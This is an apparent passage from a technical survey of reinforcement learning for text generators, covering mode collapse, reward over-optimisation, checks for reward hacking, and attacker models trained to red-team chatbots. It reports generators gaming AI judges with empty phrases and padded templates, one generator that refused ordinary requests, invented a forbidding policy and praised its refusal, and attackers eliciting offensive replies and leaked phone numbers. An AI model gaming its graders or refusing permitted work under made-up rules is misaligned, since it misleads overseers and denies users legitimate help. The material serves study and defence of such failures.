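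The first task was to write a sentence that follows logically from a given one. The 50,000 training pairs were deliberately poor, with a classifier estimating on average only a 50% chance that the second sentence followed from the first. The reward was the sum of three terms, each with a weight of 1.0: an entailment classifier's score, the text's log-probability under GPT-2, and its word overlap with the input, which was included to prevent trivial outputs.

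| Method | Sentences judged to follow | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Variety of single words | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 80.2% | 5.5 | 5.42 | 8.40 |
| Policy gradient | 94.1% | 6.3 | 5.20 | 7.99 |
| Soft Q-learning | 96.2% | 8.4 | 5.58 | 8.21 |
| Soft Q-learning, one-step equation only | 94.8% | 214.4 | 0 | 0 |

Soft Q-learning had the highest success rate and produced more varied text than policy gradient, but its text was less fluent. The generator in the last row wrote the same single token every time, and the classifier still accepted it for 95% of inputs, so the classifier's acceptance rate means little by itself.

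The second task deliberately exploited this kind of weakness. The generator had to write readable sentences that an entailment classifier would accept as following from any input. Policy gradient collapsed to a small set of sentences, even when the researchers sampled more randomly. Soft Q-learning kept more variety and fooled the classifier more often. However, the generator had learned to build sentences around one long hyphenated name that the classifier handled badly. The classifier accepted one of these sentences for 97.4% of inputs. It accepted the sample shown for policy gradient, a meaningless fragment, for 90.5%.

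In the third task, the generator wrote short prompts to make a small GPT-2 model continue a sentence on one of seven topics. The prompts didn't have to be readable. Guo and colleagues compared them with PPLM and GeDi, two methods that steer the model while it writes. PPLM's text was the most fluent, with a perplexity of 13, but was on topic only 21% of the time. GeDi's text was on topic 46% of the time, but its perplexity was 124. With soft Q-learning prompts, perplexity stayed between 26 and 29. Generating a sentence took 0.07 seconds with these prompts, compared with 5.58 for PPLM and 1.05 for GeDi, because a finished prompt adds almost no computation.

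Most of that advantage comes from using prompts, not from soft Q-learning. Five-token prompts trained with policy gradient had about the same perplexity as those trained with soft Q-learning, were on topic 64% of the time, and did better on at least three of the seven topics.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The generators in these experiments were tiny and started from random parameters. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a pretrained model with soft Q-learning is harder, and suspect the reason is that logits learned in pretraining have a different meaning from Q-values. This is a serious limitation, since nearly all current work starts from a pretrained model.

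Clavier and colleagues point out that pretraining doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, because adding 5 to every logit at some position leaves the probabilities unchanged. But this shift raises V by 5, and the consistency equation depends on V. If every reward is zero, the pretrained model is already the best policy under a KL penalty, so training should not change it. The loss is still positive, however, and the resulting updates can damage the model.

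Their method, ShiQ, measures everything relative to the reference model:

β · ( V(sₜ) − V_ref(sₜ) ) = r − β · log( π(rest | sₜ) / π_ref(rest | sₜ) )

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the left side and the logarithm are both zero. Only the reward can cause a change. The method also doesn't need a slowly updated copy. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) derives similar consistency equations for language models.

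Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on models with 7 billion parameters. On a dataset of helpful and harmless replies, ShiQ matched a method that needs pairs of replies, although ShiQ learns from single replies. It did better than the alternatives on a test of calling software functions over several turns, with rewards given during the task as well as at the end. These experiments used only stored data and compared ShiQ with other methods designed for such data, so they don't show how it would compare with GRPO using fresh samples.

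### Rewarding individual tokens

If the reward can say which tokens were good, the algorithm has less to work out. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, tried this on style transfer, such as turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one, without paired examples. Each token's reward had three parts:

- Style, with a weight of 2.0. A classifier's internal attention scores pick out the words that carry the style. Those words get the classifier's probability for the target style minus 0.5, and all others get zero.
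- Content, with a weight of 1.0. The other words get a score between −1 and 1, depending on how many of the short phrases around them match the same part of the original.
- Fluency, with a weight of 0.5. Every word gets its probability under a language model.

The usual alternative was the "roll-out" strategy, which estimates the value of a partial text by completing it and scoring the results. Human raters counted a rewrite as successful if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on style, content and fluency.

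| | Sentiment | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24% | 13% |
| Roll-out | 29% | 17% |
| Token-level rewards | 48% | 40% |
| Sampled texts needed, roll-out | 74,000 | 83,000 |
| Sampled texts needed, token-level | 25,000 | 40,000 |

Training was also four times faster on sentiment and ten times faster on formality than with roll-outs, because roll-outs have to complete the text again at every token.

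These gains are large, but the task suits the method unusually well. Changing a review's sentiment mostly means replacing a few words and leaving the rest in place. Upadhyay and colleagues judge each token only by its own reward and ignore its effect on later tokens, which would be a poor choice for generating a proof or a program. Their content reward also penalises moving a phrase within the sentence, even when the meaning stays the same.

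### Why GRPO narrows a generator's output

A generator loses some variety simply by learning to avoid mistakes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore measures variety only among correct solutions. It calculates the effective number of strategies as exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution of strategies across those solutions. If three strategies account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the correct solutions, the effective number is 2.8. If the shares become 98%, 1% and 1%, it falls to 1.1.

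Researchers often compare pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Pass@1 often rises while pass@k falls, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe this pattern as a central paradox of this kind of training.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain how GRPO comes to favour one correct strategy over others. The expected reward is the same whether a generator always uses one correct strategy or divides its attempts among ten, so the objective doesn't reward keeping the other nine. All correct texts in a group get the same advantage, so the likelier strategy gains more from each update, as in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues. In a group of 16, a strategy with a probability of 40% appears 6.4 times on average, and one with a probability of 10% appears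 1.6 times.

A strategy whose probability falls far below 1/G mostly drops out of training. At 0.1%, it appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16. In the other groups it gets no reward, and it keeps losing probability to strategies that are rewarded. Lochab and colleagues confirmed each step in a small simulation with three correct answers. Even when all three started equally likely, chance differences in the first samples grew until one took over.

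This process needs groups that contain both successes and failures. Once every text in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so most of the narrowing must happen while the generator is still improving. Narrowing can also slow that improvement. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the generator learns little from comparing texts in a group that all follow the same approach. Narrowing also occurs outside mathematics. For example, Tava's attacker ended with about 62% of its original diversity.

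*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists clipping, the reuse of old samples and premature confidence at a few key decisions as other possible causes. Clipping matters because its limits are proportional to a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the objective stops rewarding the increase, but one with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012. The DAPO variant has separate limits for increases and decreases, so a developer can loosen the upper one.

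### Changes that preserve variety

The traditional remedies are an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues note that these can destabilise training or limit the reward.

Lochab and colleagues change how GRPO divides credit among correct texts. Their method, UCPO, keeps the total the same but gives more of it to texts that the generator considers unlikely. With n correct texts in a group, text i gets the share

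wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πⱼ)

where πᵢ is its probability and τ sets the strength. If a group has two correct texts, one nine times as likely as the other, GRPO gives each half the credit. UCPO with τ = 0.5 gives the likelier one 30% and the rarer one 70%.

They compared UCPO with GRPO and five other remedies and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives pass@1 then pass@64, in percent, except in the last column, which gives the share of equations in a correct solution that don't appear in the other correct solutions.

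| Method | DeepSeek-Distill 1.5B | DeepSeek-Distill 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Distinct equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 | 0.182 |
| Entropy bonus in the objective | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 0.154 |
| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 0.181 |
| KL control on selected tokens | 41.1 / 74.0 | 48.8 / 81.7 | 31.6 / 70.3 | 0.174 |
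| Reward based on pass@k | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 0.187 |
| Less weight on easy prompts | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 | 0.184 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 0.215 |

UCPO has the best pass@64 for every model and the largest number of distinct equations. But its lead over the best alternative is under one point each time, and it lowered the smallest model's pass@1 by two points. The largest gain that Lochab and colleagues report is ten points on AIME 2024, which is three problems out of 30. The evidence is clearer that the plain entropy bonus reduced the variety of correct solutions. This can happen because a model can spread probability over many next words and still solve every problem in the same way.

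UCPO's formula has a possible side effect. Longer texts usually have lower probabilities, so as written it may also favour long answers.

Other methods change the generator's training objective. Sinha and colleagues divide each text's reward by the text's probability under the generator, which cancels the advantage that likely texts get from being sampled more often. The generator then learns to produce each text with probability proportional to its reward, which is also the goal of GFlowNet training. A KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how close the generator stays to the reference model.

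GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which aims to cover all high-reward outputs equally. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty suggests how this can work, since adding β · log(1/π_ref(y)) to the reward of a good text cancels its reference probability and makes equally good texts equally likely. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports better diversity and performance for language models and models that generate chemical structures.

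Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the collapse. The standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is "reverse" KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to reverse KL and trains the generator to match a target distribution over each group using an approximation of forward KL, which heavily penalises missing anything in the target. Li and colleagues also argue that the choice of divergence is a neglected remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues find that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, both directions tend to favour concentrated output. These positions are compatible, because forward KL can preserve only the variety that its target contains. A target built from a group's successes may contain several strategies, but it omits any that the generator didn't sample.

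*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) proposes bringing back strategies the model has lost during training through replay, which means training again on stored samples. Evolution strategies make random changes to the model's parameters and move towards those that score well, instead of using a policy gradient. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that they cover a broader range of solutions than GRPO.

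### Matching the algorithm to the reward

GRPO is a sensible default when a pretrained generator already succeeds sometimes and the reward is a single score for the whole text, such as a unit test result or a judge's rating. It doesn't need the value network that PPO uses, and its results are easy to compare with other work. The value network is worth training mainly when it can predict the final reward from a partial text.

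When successes are very rare, switching between PPO and GRPO won't help much, because both learn from the generator's own outputs. Easier versions of the task, as in LADDER, or a graded reward would give them differences in reward to learn from. If a collection of scored texts is already available, even mediocre ones, methods based on path consistency can learn from it directly. For a pretrained model, the method to use is a corrected version such as ShiQ rather than the 2021 original.

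Token-level rewards are the better choice when individual words can be judged fairly on their own, as with tone or formality. They are a poor choice for code or mathematics, where a line may look fine and still make the answer wrong.

The need for variety depends on how people will use the output. If a model answers each question only once, losing its second-best strategy does little harm. A generator of test inputs needs variety, because finding the same failure a thousand times is hardly more useful than finding it once. For that kind of work, a method designed to spread probability over good outputs is a better starting point than plain GRPO, even if the average reward ends up slightly lower.

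## Checking whether the generator has exploited its reward

A reward is most reliable on texts like the ones its designers had in mind, and training moves the generator away from those texts. For example, longer answers are often more complete among ordinary medical answers, so a judge that favours length will usually pick the better one. Rewarding length therefore helps at first. Once the answers are complete, the generator can still increase its reward by padding them, which makes them worse. This is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

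Random errors alone don't explain the decline. Suppose the measured reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high rewards then selects partly for luck, but each extra point of reward still brings half a point of quality on average. If quality falls, the errors must be of another kind. In the length example, they grow as the answers get longer.

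### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall. Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of texts. They then used PPO to train a generator against one of the smaller models, and tracked the score the large model gave the generator's output, which they called the "gold" score.

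Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the generator and its starting copy. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The score starts at zero, and the formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Setting the derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

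With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.7. The table assumes that the measured reward equals d, because Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grew roughly linearly with d.

| d | KL divergence | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 | 0 |

By the last row, the generator is no better than before training, although its measured reward is almost three times what it was at the peak. A better reward model has a smaller β. At β = 0.4, the peak moves out to d = 4.5 and rises to 1.8.

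A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Fitting α and β requires gold scores, so a developer who has only the measured reward can't use the formula to find where the gold score peaks.

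### What generators learn to do to AI judges

A generator can sometimes exploit its reward while writing almost no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to compare a generator's answers with correct ones. The generator learned to write only an empty phrase of the kind that normally introduces a solution, and the judge marked it as correct. To fix this, the researchers took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples for a judge. The retrained judges almost never accepted empty phrases, including ones that weren't in the new examples, and the smaller of them still agreed closely with human graders. However, this fix addresses only one known flaw, and a generator may find others.

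Rubric exploits are harder to spot because the answers look respectable. Mahmoud and colleagues trained generators with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them with three stronger models from different developers. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The judge made three kinds of mistake in similar proportions: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer never stated, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

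In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied generic criteria such as "well-organized" on every prompt.

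To fix this, they ignored a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. A template then earns its reward only some of the time. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model.

| | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
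| Science, about half ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given 67.5%, ten points more than the repaired run averaged late in training. Luck inflates a best score a little, but not by ten points. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers, did worse than no repair, averaging 27.0% on the medical questions.

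### A checking procedure without labels

A developer with no reference answers can still do the following:

1. Before training, sample a few thousand of the generator's texts, score them, and read the ones that score suspiciously well.
2. Every 20 steps or so, save a copy of the generator and have a second judge, never used in training, score its outputs on a fixed set of prompts.
3. Every 100 steps, have a person compare about 50 new texts with earlier ones.
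4. Plot length, repetition and entropy throughout, and plot each reward term separately.
5. Write down, before starting, which results will end the run.

The first check can show which flaw the generator is likely to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies how often the generator produces a kind of bad text by how often the judge accepts it. In a batch of 256 texts, a flaw that appears in 1% of them and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards, while one that appears in 3% and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 4.6. The generator should exploit the second flaw first, even though the judge catches it more often. In the 12 main runs where an exploit developed, this product correctly identified the first one every time, while the judge's error rate alone did so in six.

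The researchers had deliberately taught the generator these flaws, because only 19 of its 174,760 original responses contained any of them. An audit before training can easily miss flaws this rare. All the exploits in the main runs developed on hard problems, where often few texts in a group receive a reward, so GRPO gives a large advantage to a bad text that the judge wrongly accepts.

### What a second judge catches and misses

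A second judge catches errors that only the first makes. It can be a stronger, more expensive model because it grades only occasional samples. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the second judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. The warning sign is the second judge's score falling while the first judge's score rises. A constant gap between the scores may only mean that one judge is stricter.

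The second judge should come from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their mistakes when they have the same developer or underlying architecture. Changing developers helps only partly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

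Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which the second judge failed completely. They trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, trained generators against the small judges, and used GPT-OSS-120B for the final check. The check did work when the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, and it showed quality falling as the training reward rose. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

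When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both scores rose. One generator had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add text praising its own refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate public benchmark, where the generator beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Two held-out judges therefore failed to detect a pattern that was obvious to anyone reading the outputs, and that the researchers found in all of the roughly 100 they inspected.

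A second judge that applies the same rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had three strong models compare a trained generator's medical answers with the starting model's. The judges preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. It's therefore worth also asking the second judge for an overall preference without giving it a rubric.

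### Reading a small sample

Reading the generator's outputs catches absurd or manipulative text that no one thought to measure. Comparing outputs from different stages of training makes gradual changes easier to see. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise. Generators exploited these biases in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. AI monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. An AI agent that compared early and late outputs in the training logs found all six and estimated when the exploitation began to within 20 steps on average.

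A human reader can also compare old and new answers to the same prompts without knowing which is which. If quality hasn't changed, the reader will prefer the older answer in 32 or more of 50 pairs only about 3% of the time, so 32 can serve as the threshold for detecting a decline. If readers prefer the older answer 70% of the time, about 86% of 50-pair samples will reach that threshold.

Small samples miss rare problems. A trick that appears in 5% of texts has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 50, but one that appears in 1% has only a 39% chance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns of the same problem in evaluations that end early, where the rare events that matter most may not have occurred yet. Reading a few of the highest-scoring texts as well as random ones makes finding an exploit more likely, because successful exploits tend to score well. The reader also has to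 know the subject, because a false medical claim or a subtle bug can be easy to overlook.

### Plots that cost almost nothing

Simple plots of measures such as answer length and KL divergence reveal crude failures early. When the generator in the *One Token* experiment collapsed, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged. In the *Rubric Dropout* science run, every answer late in training reached the length limit. Plots of length and repetition would also reveal the usual failures of confidence rewards.

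Entropy is harder to interpret because it also falls when a generator learns to avoid mistakes. None of these plots would show a false statement that was fluent and of normal length, or the readable sentences that fooled the classifier in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

Plotting the reward terms separately shows when one is rising at another's expense. In the Summary Loop's reward, a rise of 0.1 in coverage adds 0.5, enough to offset a fall of 0.4 in fluency. With a rubric, it helps to plot criteria that require something to be present separately from those that penalise errors or require something to be absent. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the first kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share of them met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of the second kind met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, too small a change to show in the total. These plots only show changes in qualities that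 at least one term measures.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Developers can easily find reasons to continue while the reward is still rising, so a written stopping rule is useful. The rule might be to stop when the second judge's score has stayed below its best for three checks in a row, or when the reader prefers the older text in at least 32 of 50 pairs. The developer then goes back to the saved copy that the second judge scored highest. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If each reader test has about a 3% chance of one, ten tests have about a 28% chance of at least one, so it is sensible to read another 50 pairs before ending the run.

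The rule should also require someone to read the outputs after any sudden improvement. With the reasoning judges, scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, probably because the generators had learned the trick. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes a similar jump in a system that rewrites its own instructions. If the system had kept running, it would have adopted an instruction to answer "A" every time without reasoning, which scored well because the test's answers were skewed toward "A". A rule that stopped the system once steady improvement had ended prevented this, although it didn't detect the exploit. Such a rule may also stop a run that would have improved later.

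When the reward uses a rubric, the generator's own probabilities can also help reveal exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much the same generator's probability for those answers dropped without the rubric. This drop shrinks as the generator learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The drop measures how well the generator has learned the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

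Choosing the best of 30 saved copies by the second judge's score also favours copies that happen to suit that judge, so the final estimate of quality should come from a third judge or from texts that nobody has read yet.

### Is a human-read sample labelled data?

A person's verdicts on 50 texts are human judgements of outputs for the task, so in the broad sense they are labels and the method isn't label-free. A project that can't obtain any such verdicts has no independent check on its AI judges. But the verdicts aren't examples for the generator to imitate, and they don't enter the reward. If they only help to choose among 30 saved copies, they contribute at most log₂ 30, or about 5 bits, of information to the final model. In their survey of reward sources, Yang and colleagues also distinguish independent audits from human supervision of every training example.

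If the developer uses the verdicts to improve the judge, the sample becomes training data, and an independent check needs a new one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes tuning a judge on 15 code repositories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was only 51.9%. *RecurSE* (2026), a method for training AI judges on their own scores, keeps a human-verified set out of the reward and uses it only to monitor the judge and decide when to stop.

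The main reason not to train a reward model on people's verdicts from these checks is that there are too few of them. Ten rounds of 50 comparisons give 500 verdicts, whereas Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A modern language model may need fewer for training, but a check can reveal a large drop in quality with only 50.

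## Setting up an attacker, a target and a judge for red-teaming

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer wants to know which inputs make it insult people, leak private data or help with a crime. Nobody has a list of those inputs for a new model, so an attacker model has no examples to imitate. But recognising a bad reply is usually easier than finding the input that causes it. An automatic judge can score thousands of the chatbot's replies, and reinforcement learning can train the attacker using only those scores.

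The loop has four steps:

1. The attacker writes an input x.
2. The target replies with y.
3. The judge returns a score r(x, y), which is high if the reply is a failure.
4. The training algorithm makes high-scoring inputs more likely.

Training updates only the attacker. Policy-gradient methods don't need the gradient of the reward, so the target and the judge can both be black boxes, and a tester can red-team a product by sending it messages. Unlike in the earlier tasks, the reward depends on another model's reply. The target samples its replies, so the same input may succeed once and fail the next time, which adds noise to the reward.

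Red-teaming also requires a definition of a successful attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company trains for internal use, with test scenarios that each specify what the attacker controls and what counts as success. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker also wins if the target refuses a harmless request.

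### The founding experiment

The basic design comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker, writing questions meant to draw offensive replies. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability r that a reply was offensive, and the reply counted as offensive if r was at least 0.5.

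They compared four kinds of attacker:

- Zero-shot. The model continued a one-line heading for a list of questions, which didn't mention offence at all. This produced half a million different questions.
- Few-shot. The prompt also included five of those questions, drawn with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1). A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one whose reply scored 0.1.
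- Supervised. The model trained for one pass on zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. The judge had in effect turned the attacker's own output into labelled data.
- Reinforcement-learned. Training started from the supervised attacker and used A2C, a policy-gradient method that, like PPO, has a value network.

The attacker's reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's probability that the target's reply is offensive, or −3 if the attacker's text contained no question mark. The reward is 0.69 when r = 0.5 and 4.61 when r = 0.99. Both replies count as offensive in the final tally, but the second gives almost seven times the reward, so training favours replies that the judge is nearly certain are offensive.

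To limit collapse, Perez and colleagues trained with a weighted sum of a KL penalty, with weight α, and the A2C loss, with weight 1 − α. They tried α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. These small differences in α may have large effects. If both losses are on the scale of the earlier KL formula, then β = α/(1 − α), which gives 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. At the optimum, the probability of a question whose reply always scores 0.99 rises by a factor of 50^(1/β) relative to that of a question whose reply always scores 0.5. That factor is about 350 at α = 0.4 and about 9,200 at α = 0.3.

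In the results table, self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety. The last row is for questions that the paid testers wrote.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
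| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

No method was best at both drawing offensive replies and varying its questions. At α = 0.3, the attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The zero-shot attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time, but its half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies on a much wider range of subjects.

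The reinforcement-learned attacker often drew offensive replies with inoffensive questions. Only 18.9% of its questions were offensive, so at least 23.4% of all its questions were inoffensive and still drew an offensive reply. That is at least 29% of its inoffensive questions, compared with about 3% for the zero-shot attacker. These failures matter more to a developer than those caused by offensive questions, because ordinary users could run into them.

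A side experiment weakens the case for reinforcement learning at the gentler setting, α = 0.4. A 7-billion-parameter attacker using few-shot prompting, with a very strong preference for the most successful examples, drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a self-BLEU of 33.7. It nearly matched the success rate of reinforcement learning at that setting, with far more variety and no training, although 36% of its questions were themselves offensive. Reinforcement learning had a clearly higher success rate only at the settings where variety collapsed.

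The same classifier supplied the reward and the final count, so the 42.3% includes any classifier mistakes that the attacker had learned to trigger. But the method found things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 never occurred in the human testers' conversations.

Perez and colleagues also used plain programs as judges. One flagged any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with the target's training data, and it flagged 1,709 of the replies to the half a million zero-shot questions. Another searched the replies for phone numbers, and some of those it found belonged to real people.

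### A small-scale replication

In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with models that anyone could download. The attacker was GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, and the target was the chatbot BlenderBot. They used PPO and multiplied the reward by three, so a reply with r = 0.99 received a reward of 13.8. They also trained a second supervised attacker on successful few-shot questions.

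| Attacker | Self-BLEU | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 37.00 | 1.67% |
| Few-shot | 39.48 | 14.7% |
| Supervised, on zero-shot questions | 45.02 | 3.71% |
| Supervised, on few-shot questions | 50.96 | 42.05% |
| Reinforcement learning, from the zero-shot version | 38.81 | 4.15% |
| Reinforcement learning, from the few-shot version | 59.48 | 68.91% |

Reinforcement learning added 27 points to the success rate of the attacker that started at 42%, but less than half a point to that of the attacker that started at 4%. We would expect this if an attacker needs frequent successes to learn from, but the evidence is only suggestive because there is one reported result per method.

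The collapse recurred, with 83% of the most successful attacker's questions containing the same sexual word. Srivastava and colleagues point out that such an attacker is no use for finding, say, racial prejudice. Its questions also drew offensive replies from two chatbots other than BlenderBot, 74% and 45% of the time.

### Choosing the judge

A judge can miss a real failure (a false negative) or flag a harmless reply (a false positive). Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the judge's threshold if it misses too many failures, and having people check the flagged replies if too many are harmless. These fixes work for a fixed set of questions but less well in training, where an attacker rewarded for false positives will produce more of them, and people may end up checking little else.

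In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies to attacks on two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. The table covers four of the judges. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of each judge's positive verdicts that matched the human label.

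| Judge | Missed, of 48 | Wrongly flagged, of 992 | Correct when it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |

The first judge counts every reply that lacks a stock refusal as a successful attack, including jokes and nonsense. OpenAI Moderation did worst. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation. It also scored each reply without the request, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Of the 34 replies from the newer Llama model that it wrongly flagged, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. An attacker trained with this judge could earn rewards for asking about weapons even when the target refused.

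The choice of judge can also change which target looks safer. The HarmBench classifier gave an attack success rate of 4.4% for the older Llama model and 1.9% for the newer one, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to tell which model is safer. These labels reflect one person's idea of harm, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

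Giving the judge the context helps but can introduce other errors. In the conversations that Perez and colleagues used to train their judge, a human tester always spoke first and was 3.5 times as likely as the chatbot to be offensive. The judge learned to associate the opening speaker with offence, so it overestimated how offensive the attacker's questions were. Adding a greeting before each question, so that the question no longer came first, removed the bias.

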